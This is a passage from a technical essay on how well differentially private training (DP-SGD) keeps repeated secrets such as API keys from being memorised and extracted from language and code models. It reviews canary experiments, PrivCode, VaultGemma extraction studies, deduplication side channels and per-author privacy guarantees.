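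*Gradients Look Alike* (2023) uses an even more specific measure, comparing training on one fixed dataset with and without a given example. It found that many MNIST examples had much better privacy than the worst case, especially those the model classified correctly. When a secret is copied, the fixed dataset contains all the other copies, so a reassuring result is even less informative about the secret.

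Individual ε values are not a guarantee on their own either because, as Feldman and Zrnic point out, they depend on the sensitive data. If a company announced that a configuration file had an unusually high ε, readers could infer that it contained something hard to predict. Yu and colleagues suggest giving each value only to the owner of the example, or publishing noisy averages. A filter could in principle make all copies of a key share one budget, but the company would first have to find the copies.

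### Void bounds and leaks

When a group formula gives more than 100%, the bound is void, and the model may or may not reveal the secret. For the messaging key in 13 windows of VaultGemma's data, the simple conversion would give a void bound, while a better calculation would give an extremely small one for the same model. TensorFlow Privacy likewise returned an infinite ε because its arithmetic failed, although a finite value existed.

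Some weak guarantees reflect a real limitation of the training, at least against the attacker that the theory assumes. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that shuffled training for one pass with M steps either has a noise multiplier of at least 1/√(2 ln M) or gives this attacker a substantial advantage in telling neighbouring datasets apart. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.23. A better method of privacy accounting cannot remove that advantage. The paper attributes the limitation to the assumptions about the attacker, who sees every noisy update, and not to DP-SGD as an algorithm.

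When an attacker extracts a secret from a particular model, whether the leak contradicts the theory depends on the number of copies. If the secret were a random key that occupied only 12 windows of VaultGemma's data, the proven limit would make chance an implausible explanation. There would have to be a mistake somewhere, perhaps in the training code, in the count of copies or in how the service generated the key. If the key had occupied 5,502 windows, the same extraction would be consistent with the published ε of 2.

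## Experiments that plant secrets and train with differential privacy

An outsider can seldom count the training examples that contain a real secret, so a leak from a real model is hard to compare with the proven limits. Researchers avoid this problem by planting artificial secrets, called canaries. The experimenter invents a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, inserts it into exactly k examples, trains the model and tries to extract the string. The experimenter knows k, and also knows the baseline probability if the canary was drawn at random. Strings drawn the same way but left out of the data show how the model treats a secret it was not trained on.

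Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out the method in 2019 in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted sentences containing random numbers, then ranked each planted number by the model's loss against all the other numbers that could have filled the same gap. From the rank they calculated a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number ranks first among them, its exposure is about 30 bits, and if it ranks in the middle, 1 bit. Exposure can therefore reveal partial memorisation well before the model would output the number. In the tests, DP-SGD reduced exposure to a negligible level, even when ε was so large that the formal guarantee was almost meaningless.

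A year later, Swaroop Ramaswamy and colleagues planted canaries shared by several users in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*. They trained a next-word model for phone keyboards with user-level differential privacy. They added artificial users to the real ones, and varied how many artificial users had each canary and how often each user repeated it. The model memorised some of the canaries that many users shared, but none that belonged to a single user. This is expected, because the guarantee limits each user's total influence but not how many users can have the same secret.

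### Five canaries in PrivCode

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on PrivCode, which trains a small model with DP-SGD and then trains a larger model on the small model's synthetic code. They planted an email address, a person's name, an IP address, a password and a username, but no API key or private key. Each canary was an example value at the end of a short Python snippet. For instance, the email address appeared in a call to a function that checks the format of email addresses. The prompt paired with the snippet asked for such a function and contained no personal data.

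The team inserted each canary 5, 10, 50 or 100 times. They then gave the larger model test-set prompts that described similar tasks and sampled its answers. The leakage rate is the share of the five canaries that appeared in at least one answer.

| Larger model | 5 copies, no privacy | 10 copies, no privacy | 100 copies, no privacy | 5, 10 or 100 copies, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
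| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 15% | 65% | 75% | 0% |

Without differential privacy, most of the increase came between five and ten copies. The planted IP address appeared in no answers at five copies, in about 26 on average at ten, and in about 33 at 100. A model could occasionally produce this address by chance, because its prefix, 10.0.0, is common in example code and leaves at most 256 possible endings. The absence of the address at five copies suggests that this rarely happened.

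Each zero at ε = 4 is imprecise because it comes from only five canaries. If each canary independently had a 45% chance of leaking, all five would still stay hidden about 5% of the time, so zero out of five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true leakage rate of up to 45%. Pooling the four models would lower this limit to 14% if they gave 20 independent results. But they shared the same five canaries and were all trained on synthetic code written by the same kind of small model, so the real limit lies somewhere between 14% and 45%.

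The zeros are also well outside the range where the simple group formula limits leakage. With the team's ε of 4 and δ of 10⁻⁵, the formula limits the chance of leaking a random key to 3% if the key is in three training examples, and allows complete leakage if it is in four. Every number of copies in the test was higher than that.

The result at 100 copies is more surprising given the previous section's rough comparison of pull and noise. PrivCode's reported training settings are 100 steps, a sampling rate of 1.31% and a noise multiplier of 0.63. At these settings, the combined pull of five copies in the same direction at full strength would about equal the noise, and that of 100 copies would be about 21 times as large as the noise. The planted copies were identical, so they pulled in the same direction. If the canaries really did stay out of the model, noise masking their combined pull is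 probably not the whole reason.

This may be partly because the small model changed too little during training to memorise any new string. A hundred steps at that sampling rate amount to about 1.3 passes over the data, and the learning rate was a twentieth of the one Catal and colleagues used for their code models.

The form of a model's answers could also affect its score. In one example, the researchers asked for a function that joins first and last names. The model fine-tuned without differential privacy added a list of example users, with names and company email addresses partly copied from the training data. The private models, at ε = 1, 4 and 10, wrote only the function. The canaries were also example values, so a model that usually leaves out examples would score zero on this test whether or not it had memorised the canaries.

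### Canaries in the prompt

PrivCode++ protects prompts as well as code, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with canaries in the code, in the prompt, or in both. The table gives average leakage over the same four larger models at 100 copies.

| Where the canary was | Ordinary fine-tuning | PrivCode, ε = 4 | PrivCode++, ε = 4 | PrivCode++ without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
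| Prompt only | 35% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Code and prompt | 85% | 25% | 0% | 20% |

When the canary was in both places, PrivCode leaked 20% of the canaries from three of the models and 40% from the fourth. This is consistent with its guarantee, which doesn't cover prompts, and with its reuse of the original prompts to train the larger model. At five and ten copies, PrivCode leaked none of the canaries that were in both places.

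PrivCode++ never passes the original prompts on. During private training, it learns to represent each snippet as a list of numbers. To create synthetic data, it draws such lists at random, the small model turns them into code, and a public model writes a new prompt for each piece. PrivCode++ leaked no canaries at ε = 4, wherever they were placed and whether there were 5, 10 or 100 copies.

Without differential privacy, the PrivCode++ process leaked 10% of the code canaries (last column of the table), compared with 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the reduction therefore came from training the larger model on synthetic code. Differential privacy can account only for the drop from 10% to zero, which is two leaks among 20 combinations of model and canary. Across all three placements, there were seven leaks in 60 combinations without differential privacy and none in 60 with it. The noise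 probably helped, but the combinations are too closely related for an ordinary significance test.

It is unclear whether the original PrivCode result has the same weakness. The first paper describes its non-private figures as coming from PrivCode's own process with the privacy turned off. The second reports the same figures for code canaries in 11 of 12 cases, but describes them as results of ordinary fine-tuning. If the second description is correct, the original comparison changed both the noise and the use of synthetic code, so the fall from 75% to zero cannot be credited to differential privacy alone.

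A canary in the private data reaches the larger model only after several steps. The small model must memorise it and write it into a synthetic snippet. That snippet must run without errors, and a public model's description of it must be close enough to the prompt. PrivCode kept 15,311 of 55,500 synthetic snippets after these checks, and PrivCode++ kept 29,855 of 50,000. The checks do not test for secrets, but they discard many snippets that might contain one. Finally, the larger model must learn the canary from the synthetic copies that remain.

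The researchers tested only the larger model, so the results give little information about the small model, the one trained with DP-SGD. A company that released the small model would still have the formal guarantee, but little evidence from these tests to support it.

The attacks may also have been too weak to find what the larger models had memorised. For PrivCode++, the team wrote many function headers designed to draw out personal data and searched the outputs for exact matches. This reasonably imitates a curious user, but an attacker with part of the original file could supply the exact lines before the secret, and one with the model's token probabilities could rank the canary against alternatives, as Carlini and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues' procedure for extracting real keys, which also relied on the text the model generated, recovered less than a quarter of the keys that Nie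 and colleagues' search found in the same models.

The team also tried membership inference, using each example's loss as the score. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen examples, the attack correctly flagged 70% of the training examples of Qwen2.5-Coder after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.5% after PrivCode and 2.6% after PrivCode++. Random guessing would flag 10%. A result well below that suggests the training and unseen examples differed in some way unrelated to membership, so the 2.6% is not good evidence that the model retained no trace of its training data.

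### Snippets that repeat without planting

Catal and colleagues tested text already in their training files instead of planting secrets, which let them test DP-SGD directly, without synthetic data in between. They fine-tuned six code models from three families (CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder), each without differential privacy and at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. They drew 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens from the training files, gave each model the first half of each snippet and sampled five continuations. A snippet counted as memorised if any continuation matched the second half exactly or was very similar in wording, structure and data flow. The team excluded snippets the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

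Frequency strongly predicted memorisation. Across broad types of text, such as licences, documentation and code, a one-unit increase in the team's measure of frequency multiplied the odds of memorisation by 3.17. Across types of code statement, such as imports and loops, it multiplied them by 8.91. Greater complexity, which the team measured by how poorly a snippet compressed, multiplied the odds by 0.60 and 0.38 respectively. The study does not show which effect would be stronger for a random key in ten files.

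All three privacy settings reduced memorisation, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. At ε = 1 and 0.1, the reduction had a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six models, so memorisation fell in all six. If actual memorisation were close to the formal limits, the difference between ε = 10 and ε = 0.1 should have been easy to see. Some of the reduction may come from clipping, or from generally slower learning at any of these settings.

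The reduction in memorisation also varied by type of text. At ε = 10, memorisation of licences fell by about 70%, of import statements by nearly 100%, and of control flow, such as loops and conditions, by about 20%. Licences remained the most memorised type. They are also the most heavily copied text in most code collections, so this result is the most relevant to copied secrets. It shows that DP-SGD can leave much repeated text recoverable.

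However, it is a weak test for keys. Licences made up only 0.7% of the snippets, or about 21, so a few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably. They are also standard text that the models had almost certainly seen before fine-tuning. The team removed snippets that the original models completed, but sampling five continuations can miss text that a model has memorised. Some of the remaining licence memorisation may therefore come from the original training, which had no differential privacy. To illustrate the difference between a secret and its format, the team uses a snippet containing an email address. The private model kept the format but did not reproduce the address.

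A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also memorise nothing from it. The private models here did about as well as the non-private ones on programming problems, including 45 drawn from the training files, but predicted unseen code from the same projects slightly worse. Good scores on general programming problems may come mostly from training before fine-tuning, so they do not prove that the models learned much from the private files.

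### Personal data that appears in many records

Outside code, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, measured how leakage under DP-SGD varied with the number of copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, both with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and without it. They then generated about four million tokens from each model, starting from an empty prompt, and counted how many of the names, addresses and other identifying strings in the training data appeared, excluding strings that a public model also produced.

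For the largest of the three model sizes compared in this test, differential privacy cut the share of strings recovered from 23% to 3% for the court cases, from 7.2% to 2.3% for the emails, and from 13.6% to 6.5% for the reviews. It reduced leakage by a factor of between two and eight but did not eliminate it.

Their explanation builds on Brown and colleagues' argument about shared secrets. Record-level privacy hides who contributed a piece of text, but not necessarily whom the text is about, because it counts the same privacy loss for using a record whether or not other records repeat the information.

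In the models trained without differential privacy, how often a string appeared in generated text rose roughly in proportion to its number of copies in the training data. In the private models, strings consistently appeared about a tenth as often. If that frequency also rises in proportion to the number of copies, a name in 100 records would leak from a private model about as often as a name in ten records leaks from an ordinary one. Private training would then reduce leakage by a constant factor, which enough copies would offset. Lukas and colleagues note that earlier work on models trained from scratch found that leakage rose faster than in proportion to the number of copies, so the relationship may differ for large code models.

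For keys, the effect of length may be more important. The researchers saw the private models leak short strings, but none of the long ones that the ordinary models leaked. An API key usually takes many tokens, and an attacker needs all of them. Short, common names are also easier to produce by chance, which may explain some of the 3% leakage that remained for court cases. That figure hardly changed with model size, which is consistent with chance, since memorisation normally grows with model size. Without privacy, leakage rose from 9% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

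*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results with newer models. The main dataset was 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, and the task was to write the follow-up plan. Patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input, so the models never had to write them. To attack a model, the team gave it the 50 tokens before a name and let it continue. A stronger version of the attack also supplied the name's first letter.

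With Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over several training runs, differential privacy reduced the number of outputs that matched any name in the dataset from 1,562 to 327. When the first letter was supplied, the number fell only from 9,835 to 7,013. Exact matches, where the output was the name that belonged in the gap, fell from 46 to 27, about 40%. In single runs at 8 billion parameters, without the first letter, the private model produced 13 exact matches and the ordinary fine-tuned model produced eight.

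Many of these matches are probably not leaks. Before any fine-tuning, the 1B model produced 1,940 matches with names in the dataset, and 9,638 when given the first letter. A model that guesses common German names will match many in a large hospital's records. One run at ε = 2 produced 17,405 matches, more than either the original model or the ordinary fine-tuned one. A stricter privacy setting should not increase memorisation, so the increase probably came from a change in which names the model tends to guess. Random canaries would have avoided this problem because a model has practically no chance of guessing them.

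In contrast to Lukas and colleagues, Szep and colleagues found that the number of copies explained only 24% of the variation in how often names leaked from the ordinary 1B model. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, which were irrelevant to the task, and the model memorised those names only when the team raised the learning rate tenfold. Copying could still be harmful in code, because a code model has to predict the keys in its training files, whereas the hospital models only received the names as input. But the result suggests that experiments should vary more than the number of copies.

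### A test of copy count under DP-SGD alone

A more direct experiment would plant random keys in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to several hundred training examples, train a code model with DP-SGD, and attack that same model. This would show how leakage varies with the number of copies, with no synthetic data or filters in between. Lukas and colleagues came close to this with personal data, but their strings were not random and they did not control the number of copies. Stock and colleagues used a random secret, a made-up credit card number, but they sampled one sentence more often instead of placing the secret in many separate examples.

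The curve would show how much of the gap between theory and measurement is real. If leakage under PrivCode's training settings began at four or five copies, the theory would predict actual leakage fairly well. If it began only at several hundred, copied keys would be much safer than anyone has proved, at least against the attacks in the experiment.

Such a test would need many more than five canaries. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of keys leak at a given number of copies, an experimenter would need to test about 300 independent keys and find no leaks. The attack should prompt the model with the exact text before each key and also measure exposure, since a model can partly memorise a key without ever outputting it.

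Experiments should also vary the text around each key. PrivCode's canaries came with the same snippet every time, as if one file had been sampled repeatedly. Varied text should slow memorisation, because the copies' gradients align less well, but a model that did learn a key from several contexts might reveal it in response to more kinds of prompts. Planting half of the keys in identical snippets and half in varied ones would measure both effects.

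Finally, the experimenter should train one model with clipping and no noise. If that model leaked as few planted keys as the fully private one, the protection in practice would come from clipping, and adding more noise to lower ε would make the model worse at writing code without reducing leaks further.

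## Extraction tests on VaultGemma, a released model trained with differential privacy

Most experiments with planted secrets use small training runs. VaultGemma allows a test at a much larger scale, because Google released its weights in September 2025 and anyone can try to extract training data from them. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2 27B, a much larger model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma is therefore a general language model trained on a lot of code, not a specialised code model.

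Google wrote in the model card that, to its knowledge, VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. No larger one appears to have followed by December 2026. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

Training with differential privacy made the model considerably weaker. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, *VaultGemma* reports a score of 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. A model that has learned less also tends to reproduce less of its training data, which complicates every comparison with ordinary models.

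### Google's test

The VaultGemma team took about a million samples from the training data, spread uniformly across its sources. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a passage as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the continuation was within an edit distance of 10%. VaultGemma produced no match of either kind, while every ordinary Gemma model produced some. Newer Gemma models produced fewer than older ones, but VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe, so later improvements to the recipe cannot explain its result.

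There were no matches in the test, but the model may still be able to complete some passages. If it could complete a share r of all such passages, the chance of seeing no match in n independent samples would be (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so the test shows with 95% confidence that r is below about 3 in a million. If VaultGemma's data contains 12.7 billion windows, the model could still complete up to about 38,000 of them.

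The test also had little chance of finding any particular copied secret. Most passages in a huge collection occur only once or a few times, so uniform sampling mostly tests those. If every window was equally likely to be sampled, the sample had about a 0.2% chance of including a key that appeared in 24 windows, and about a 35% chance of including one that appeared in 5,502. Even if a window containing the key was sampled, the test used only 100 of its 1,024 tokens and would probably have missed the key.

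Google acknowledged when it announced *VaultGemma* that the model can still supply facts that many training sequences contain. Google also filtered some personal information and other sensitive data out of the training data, but it does not say whether the filters looked for API keys. If they did, a failure to extract a key from VaultGemma might be due entirely to the filtering and not to DP-SGD.

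### Text with many copies

Diwan and colleagues tested the kind of text that uniform sampling mostly misses. They used a public set of passages from the Pile, a large open collection of text and code for training language models. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first half is always followed by the same second half. The set leaves out passages whose second half repeats itself or already appears in the first. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, the team had 14,460 passages. They gave each model the first half of each passage and counted how often it produced the second.

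| Model | Exact match | Within 10% edit distance | Exact match in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, roughly 30% fewer than Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B. The relative gap grew when the team asked for 75 tokens instead of 50. VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3% and Gemma 2 2B's to 7.8%, so VaultGemma's rate went from 70% of Gemma 2 2B's to 55%. Similarly, Lukas and colleagues found that their differentially private models leaked short pieces of personal data but no long ones.

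Diwan and colleagues attribute Google's zero to uniform sampling, but that doesn't easily reconcile it with this 7.6%. Uniform sampling also picks up repeated text, in proportion to its share of the data. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of passages like those from the Pile, Google's million samples probably included no more than about 40 of them, since a larger number would very likely have produced at least one match. That seems low for a mixture of web pages and code, which usually contains many licences and templates. Google may have removed most of the repeated text before training, or the Pile passages may be unusually easy to complete. Outsiders could tell which if Google published how many copies each of its test passages had.

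### A hash and a template

One of VaultGemma's completions matters more for secrets than the overall rate does. Given the first half of a cryptographic hash, the model produced the second half exactly. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different string. This one comes from a tag that web developers paste into their pages to load jQuery, a popular JavaScript library. Browsers use the hash to check that they have received the right file. Diwan and colleagues call it a SHA-1 hash, but the tag's label is sha384, a longer type. Half of a SHA-384 hash is 192 bits, which is longer than the whole messaging key.

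No model could produce these 192 bits by chance, so VaultGemma must have memorised them. The hash is public and grants no access, but to a language model it is much like an API key, a long run of unpredictable characters in a familiar context. A model trained with ε = 2 can evidently reproduce such a string when enough windows contain it.

The hash almost certainly occupied more than 100 windows of VaultGemma's data, provided that the model's truncated batches do not change the proven limits much. For a random 128-bit key in 100 windows, the chance of extraction is at most 7 × 10⁻⁸, and the limit for a longer string is no higher. Multiplied by the 14,460 passages in the test, that limit is still only about 0.1%. A count above 100 is easy to believe because so many web pages contain the tag. In 10,000 windows, the hash's combined pull could have been about 200 times the noise.

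VaultGemma also completed part of a template file for iPhone apps from Xcode, Apple's programming environment. The file's comments explain in ordinary English what an app should do when something like a phone call interrupts it. The model may have memorised the file, but it may also have learned the wording from tutorials or other versions of the template, and it could predict parts of the text from general patterns in English. This completion is much weaker evidence of memorisation than the hash, and the owner of a key can learn very little from it.

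Both teams' results are consistent with a guarantee that covers single windows. Google found no memorised text in a sample of mostly rare text, and removing one of the hundreds or thousands of windows that contain the jQuery hash would hardly change how well the model completes the hash.

### How much of the 7.6% is memorisation

Some of the 1,100 exact completions may be predictable text, like the Xcode template, rather than arbitrary text, like the hash. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that producing a training passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model does so more readily than it produces comparable text it never trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles written later. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it matched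 7.54% of the training passages, and the later passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the match rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, all of it from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

This is encouraging for the VaultGemma test, which also used 50 tokens. But Diwan and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and licences and templates are easier to predict than encyclopaedia articles. Newer text of the same kind could serve as a control. For example, each new version of jQuery has a new hash, and no model should be able to complete the hash of a version released after its training.

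Cooper and colleagues also show that a model can memorise text without being likely to output it. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Google's finding of zero memorisation covers only the text that VaultGemma generated. Since the weights are public, anyone could check the model's token probabilities for memorisation that Google's test may have missed.

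The 30% reduction also does not measure the effect of DP-SGD alone, because the models differ in other ways. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice as large, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if none of the models had memorised them.

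No one can plot the 7.6% on a curve of leakage against number of copies, because Google's training mixture is not public. Each passage had at least five copies in the Pile, but a passage with five copies there may have had thousands in VaultGemma's data, or none. The team also did not test any live passwords or keys.

Diwan and colleagues looked for personal data by filling ten common first names into six templates, such as the start of a sentence that gives someone's email address. They confirmed that the answers to two of 200 queries contained details of a real person. This is weak evidence of memorisation. The templates and names allow only 60 different prompts, and a repeated prompt would normally get the same answer because the model always chose the most likely next token. An invented employee with a common name can also match a real person by chance. Diwan and colleagues say that the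 result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they could not check the training data.

### Fine-tuning VaultGemma on new secrets

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its original training data. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it and three ordinary models on 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, repeating each between one and 50 times among 75,000 other examples. This is close to a controlled test of how leakage depends on the number of copies, although it used contact details rather than random keys and none of the models were code models.

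After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma leaked 6.3% of the details copied 20 times and 45.8% of those copied 50 times. The corresponding rates for Gemma 3 1B were 7.7% and 61.7%. Gemma 2 2B leaked details after far fewer copies, with 88% extractable at ten. Private pretraining may have slightly increased the number of copies needed to extract details, but it did not prevent extraction.

After fine-tuning with DP-SGD at ε = 5, the team extracted nothing from any of the four models in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. With clipping but no noise, VaultGemma still leaked about 45% of the details at 50 copies, and Gemma 3 1B leaked 83%, more than it did without clipping.

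However, the privately fine-tuned VaultGemma did worse than the other three models on all the tasks it was meant to learn. It sorted news stories into four topics with 48% accuracy and scored 32% on a language task with three possible answers, about the same as guessing. Gemma 2 2B is the better test, because it scored 74% on the language task and still leaked nothing. The simple group formula gives no limit for 50 copies at ε = 5, so the models were safer than the formula guarantees, at least against attackers who supplied the preceding text and tried up to ten times.

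### Facts with few copies

DP-SGD treats a secret in one file and an obscure fact in one article alike, so a model that cannot learn the secret will have trouble learning the fact too. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately VaultGemma and several ordinary models write about different topics. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. A second language model then split the text into claims and checked each against the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that the article supported.

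| Wikipedia articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| 124 on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| 250 chosen at random | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma's training data probably included the science articles, which are newer than GPT-2. VaultGemma still did no better than GPT-2 on these topics, many of which are obscure, such as a method of delivering drugs through hair follicles. It did much better on AI, perhaps because so many web pages discuss products like ChatGPT.

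The ordinary Gemma models were more accurate than VaultGemma on all three sets. Ramesh and colleagues point out that no ordinary model matches VaultGemma exactly, so these gaps may have other causes besides DP-SGD. The automatic checker also often disagreed with human readers about whether an article supported a claim.

The team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, so that they could control how often each fact appeared. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once in each pass over the data. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass (900 times over the whole run).

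Those numbers do not carry over to VaultGemma. The invented dataset had only 580 examples and each batch had about 64, so the noise was large relative to the training signal from each batch. Google's researchers found that learning under differential privacy depends largely on the ratio of noise to batch size. VaultGemma was trained with about half a million windows per batch, and its ratio was thousands of times smaller than GPT-2's at ε = 13. This helps explain how it could learn the jQuery hash despite a much stricter ε.

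## Ways to protect secrets that appear in many files

### Deduplication

The simplest way to strengthen the guarantee for a copied secret is to remove the extra copies before training. If a company could cut the number of windows containing the messaging key from 24 to one, the limits for a single copy would apply.

Whole-file deduplication keeps one file from each set of identical files. It removes the forked copies of config.yaml, but it keeps the blogger's tutorial, and the library's configuration file if anyone has changed a line of it. Substring deduplication removes repeated runs of tokens above a minimum length, even when the documents containing them differ, so it can find the key in all three files if the minimum is low enough. If the key takes up 32 tokens and the files share another ten around it, the repeated run is 42 tokens long, and a minimum of 50 misses it. A minimum of 30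 finds the key but also matches many licence headers and import statements.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that some deduplication programs keep one copy of repeated text and others delete every copy. Deleting every copy protects a secret better because no copy remains for the model to memorise.

In practice, deduplication misses some near-duplicates, as it did in the Enron emails and OLMo-3's curated training data. It also provides no guarantee by itself about the copies that remain.

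### How deduplication can break the guarantee

DP-SGD's guarantee applies to the data that enters training. If a company deduplicates its files first, adding one file to the original collection can change which other files remain.

Suppose a program scores every pair of files for similarity from 0 to 1, links any pair that scores at least 0.8, and keeps one file from each linked group. The data contains two clusters of 100 similar configuration files, one for each of two web frameworks. Files in the same cluster score 0.75 with each other and files in different clusters score 0.6, so the program links none of them and keeps all 200. Then a developer publishes a file that supports both frameworks and scores 0.82 with every one of the 200. The program now links all 201 files and keeps only the new one. The collections with and without the new file differ by one file before deduplication and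 by 201 afterwards, but the reported ε covers a difference of one.

An attacker can exploit deduplication deliberately, since anyone can publish code. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with images by making 256 altered versions of a target photograph, each close enough to count as a duplicate of the target but not of the others. If the target was in the data, deduplication removed the altered versions, and the attacker could tell from the model's behaviour that they were missing. The team trained 128 models with DP-SGD after deduplication. For stated ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, they estimated true values of at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The higher estimates presumably involve extrapolation, because an ε of 22 corresponds to error rates below one in a billion, which can't be measured directly with 128 models.

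This attack reveals whether a file was in the data, not a key inside it. Suppose deduplication leaves only one window containing the messaging key, and chooses what to remove based on which texts match, regardless of the key's 32 characters. The rest of the training data would then be the same whatever the key was, so a model trained only on that data would have no information about the key. The single-copy limit on extraction comes from comparing training with and without the remaining window, so it still holds even though the stated ε is wrong for the original collection.

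This argument may be weaker if an attacker can plant guesses. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack on text in which the attacker knows the words on either side of an unknown word and plants a set of strings for each possible value. A correct guess causes deletions that join two unusual phrases, and the model then assigns the joined phrase a higher probability. This could reveal a medical condition on a form, or perhaps the first character or two of a key, but each further hexadecimal character multiplies the number of guesses by 16.

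*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) calculates how much of the guarantee remains after deduplication. In the paper's version of deduplication, one file can affect at most as many other files as there are in the largest cluster of near-duplicates, or twice that many if neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement. For plain Gaussian noise and a largest cluster of ten, the paper's formula raises the limit on the Rényi divergence about 200-fold, roughly as much as group privacy would for 15 examples.

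They expect the effect to be small because near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. However, their formula depends on the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates, and a collection of public code could easily contain a cluster of thousands. The formula also assumes that no possible dataset has a larger cluster. Hu and colleagues suggest a private test that refuses to train when the data comes too close to breaking such an assumption. They worked this out in detail for a different preprocessing step, and say that the same approach would apply to others.

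A company can avoid the problem for some copies by choosing files without reading them. Ganesh and colleagues, in their work on emails with several owners, point out that selecting examples causes no privacy loss under their definition if the selection ignores the examples' contents. GitHub records which repositories are forks, so a company could leave out forks without reading their files, but the tutorial would remain in the training data.

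Debenedetti and colleagues recommend deduplicating training data even though their attack exploits deduplication, because they consider repeated data a much greater risk. That seems right for random keys. A company that deduplicates should state that its ε applies to the deduplicated data.

### Guarantees for larger units and several copies

A company can add enough noise to protect a secret without removing its copies. With plain Gaussian noise, k copies with aligned gradients need k times as much noise to get the same protection as one copy, because together they can shift the sum of clipped gradients k times as far. For 24 copies, VaultGemma's noise multiplier would have to rise from 0.614 to about 14.7.

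Random sampling may reduce the noise required, because a batch seldom contains all k copies of a secret. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, conjecture that k times the noise is always enough, and prove a weaker version for Rényi divergence. Larger batches can make up for the extra noise, but they take more computation and raise the sampling rate, which requires more noise.

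To use this approach, the company sets a maximum number of copies per secret, removes any beyond it, and uses Ganesh's method to calculate the privacy loss for a group of that size. The guarantee fails for any secret with more copies than the maximum. Enforcing the maximum also requires searching the contents of the files, which reintroduces the side channel that deduplication creates.

Setting a maximum for each author is easier because the commit history already lists authors. Two methods are common for training with a per-author guarantee. In the first, the company keeps a limited number of examples from each author, runs ordinary DP-SGD on them, and adds enough noise to protect each author's examples as a group. In the second, each step samples authors instead of examples, averages the gradients of each author's examples, and clips that average once to norm C. If the developer had pasted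 the messaging key into ten files, the second method would limit the files' combined contribution to any step to C.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (*Mind the Privacy Unit!*, 2024) compared the two methods by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on 240,173 Enron emails, with each sender as the privacy unit. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. The table shows results for the first method with different maximums.

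| Emails kept per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
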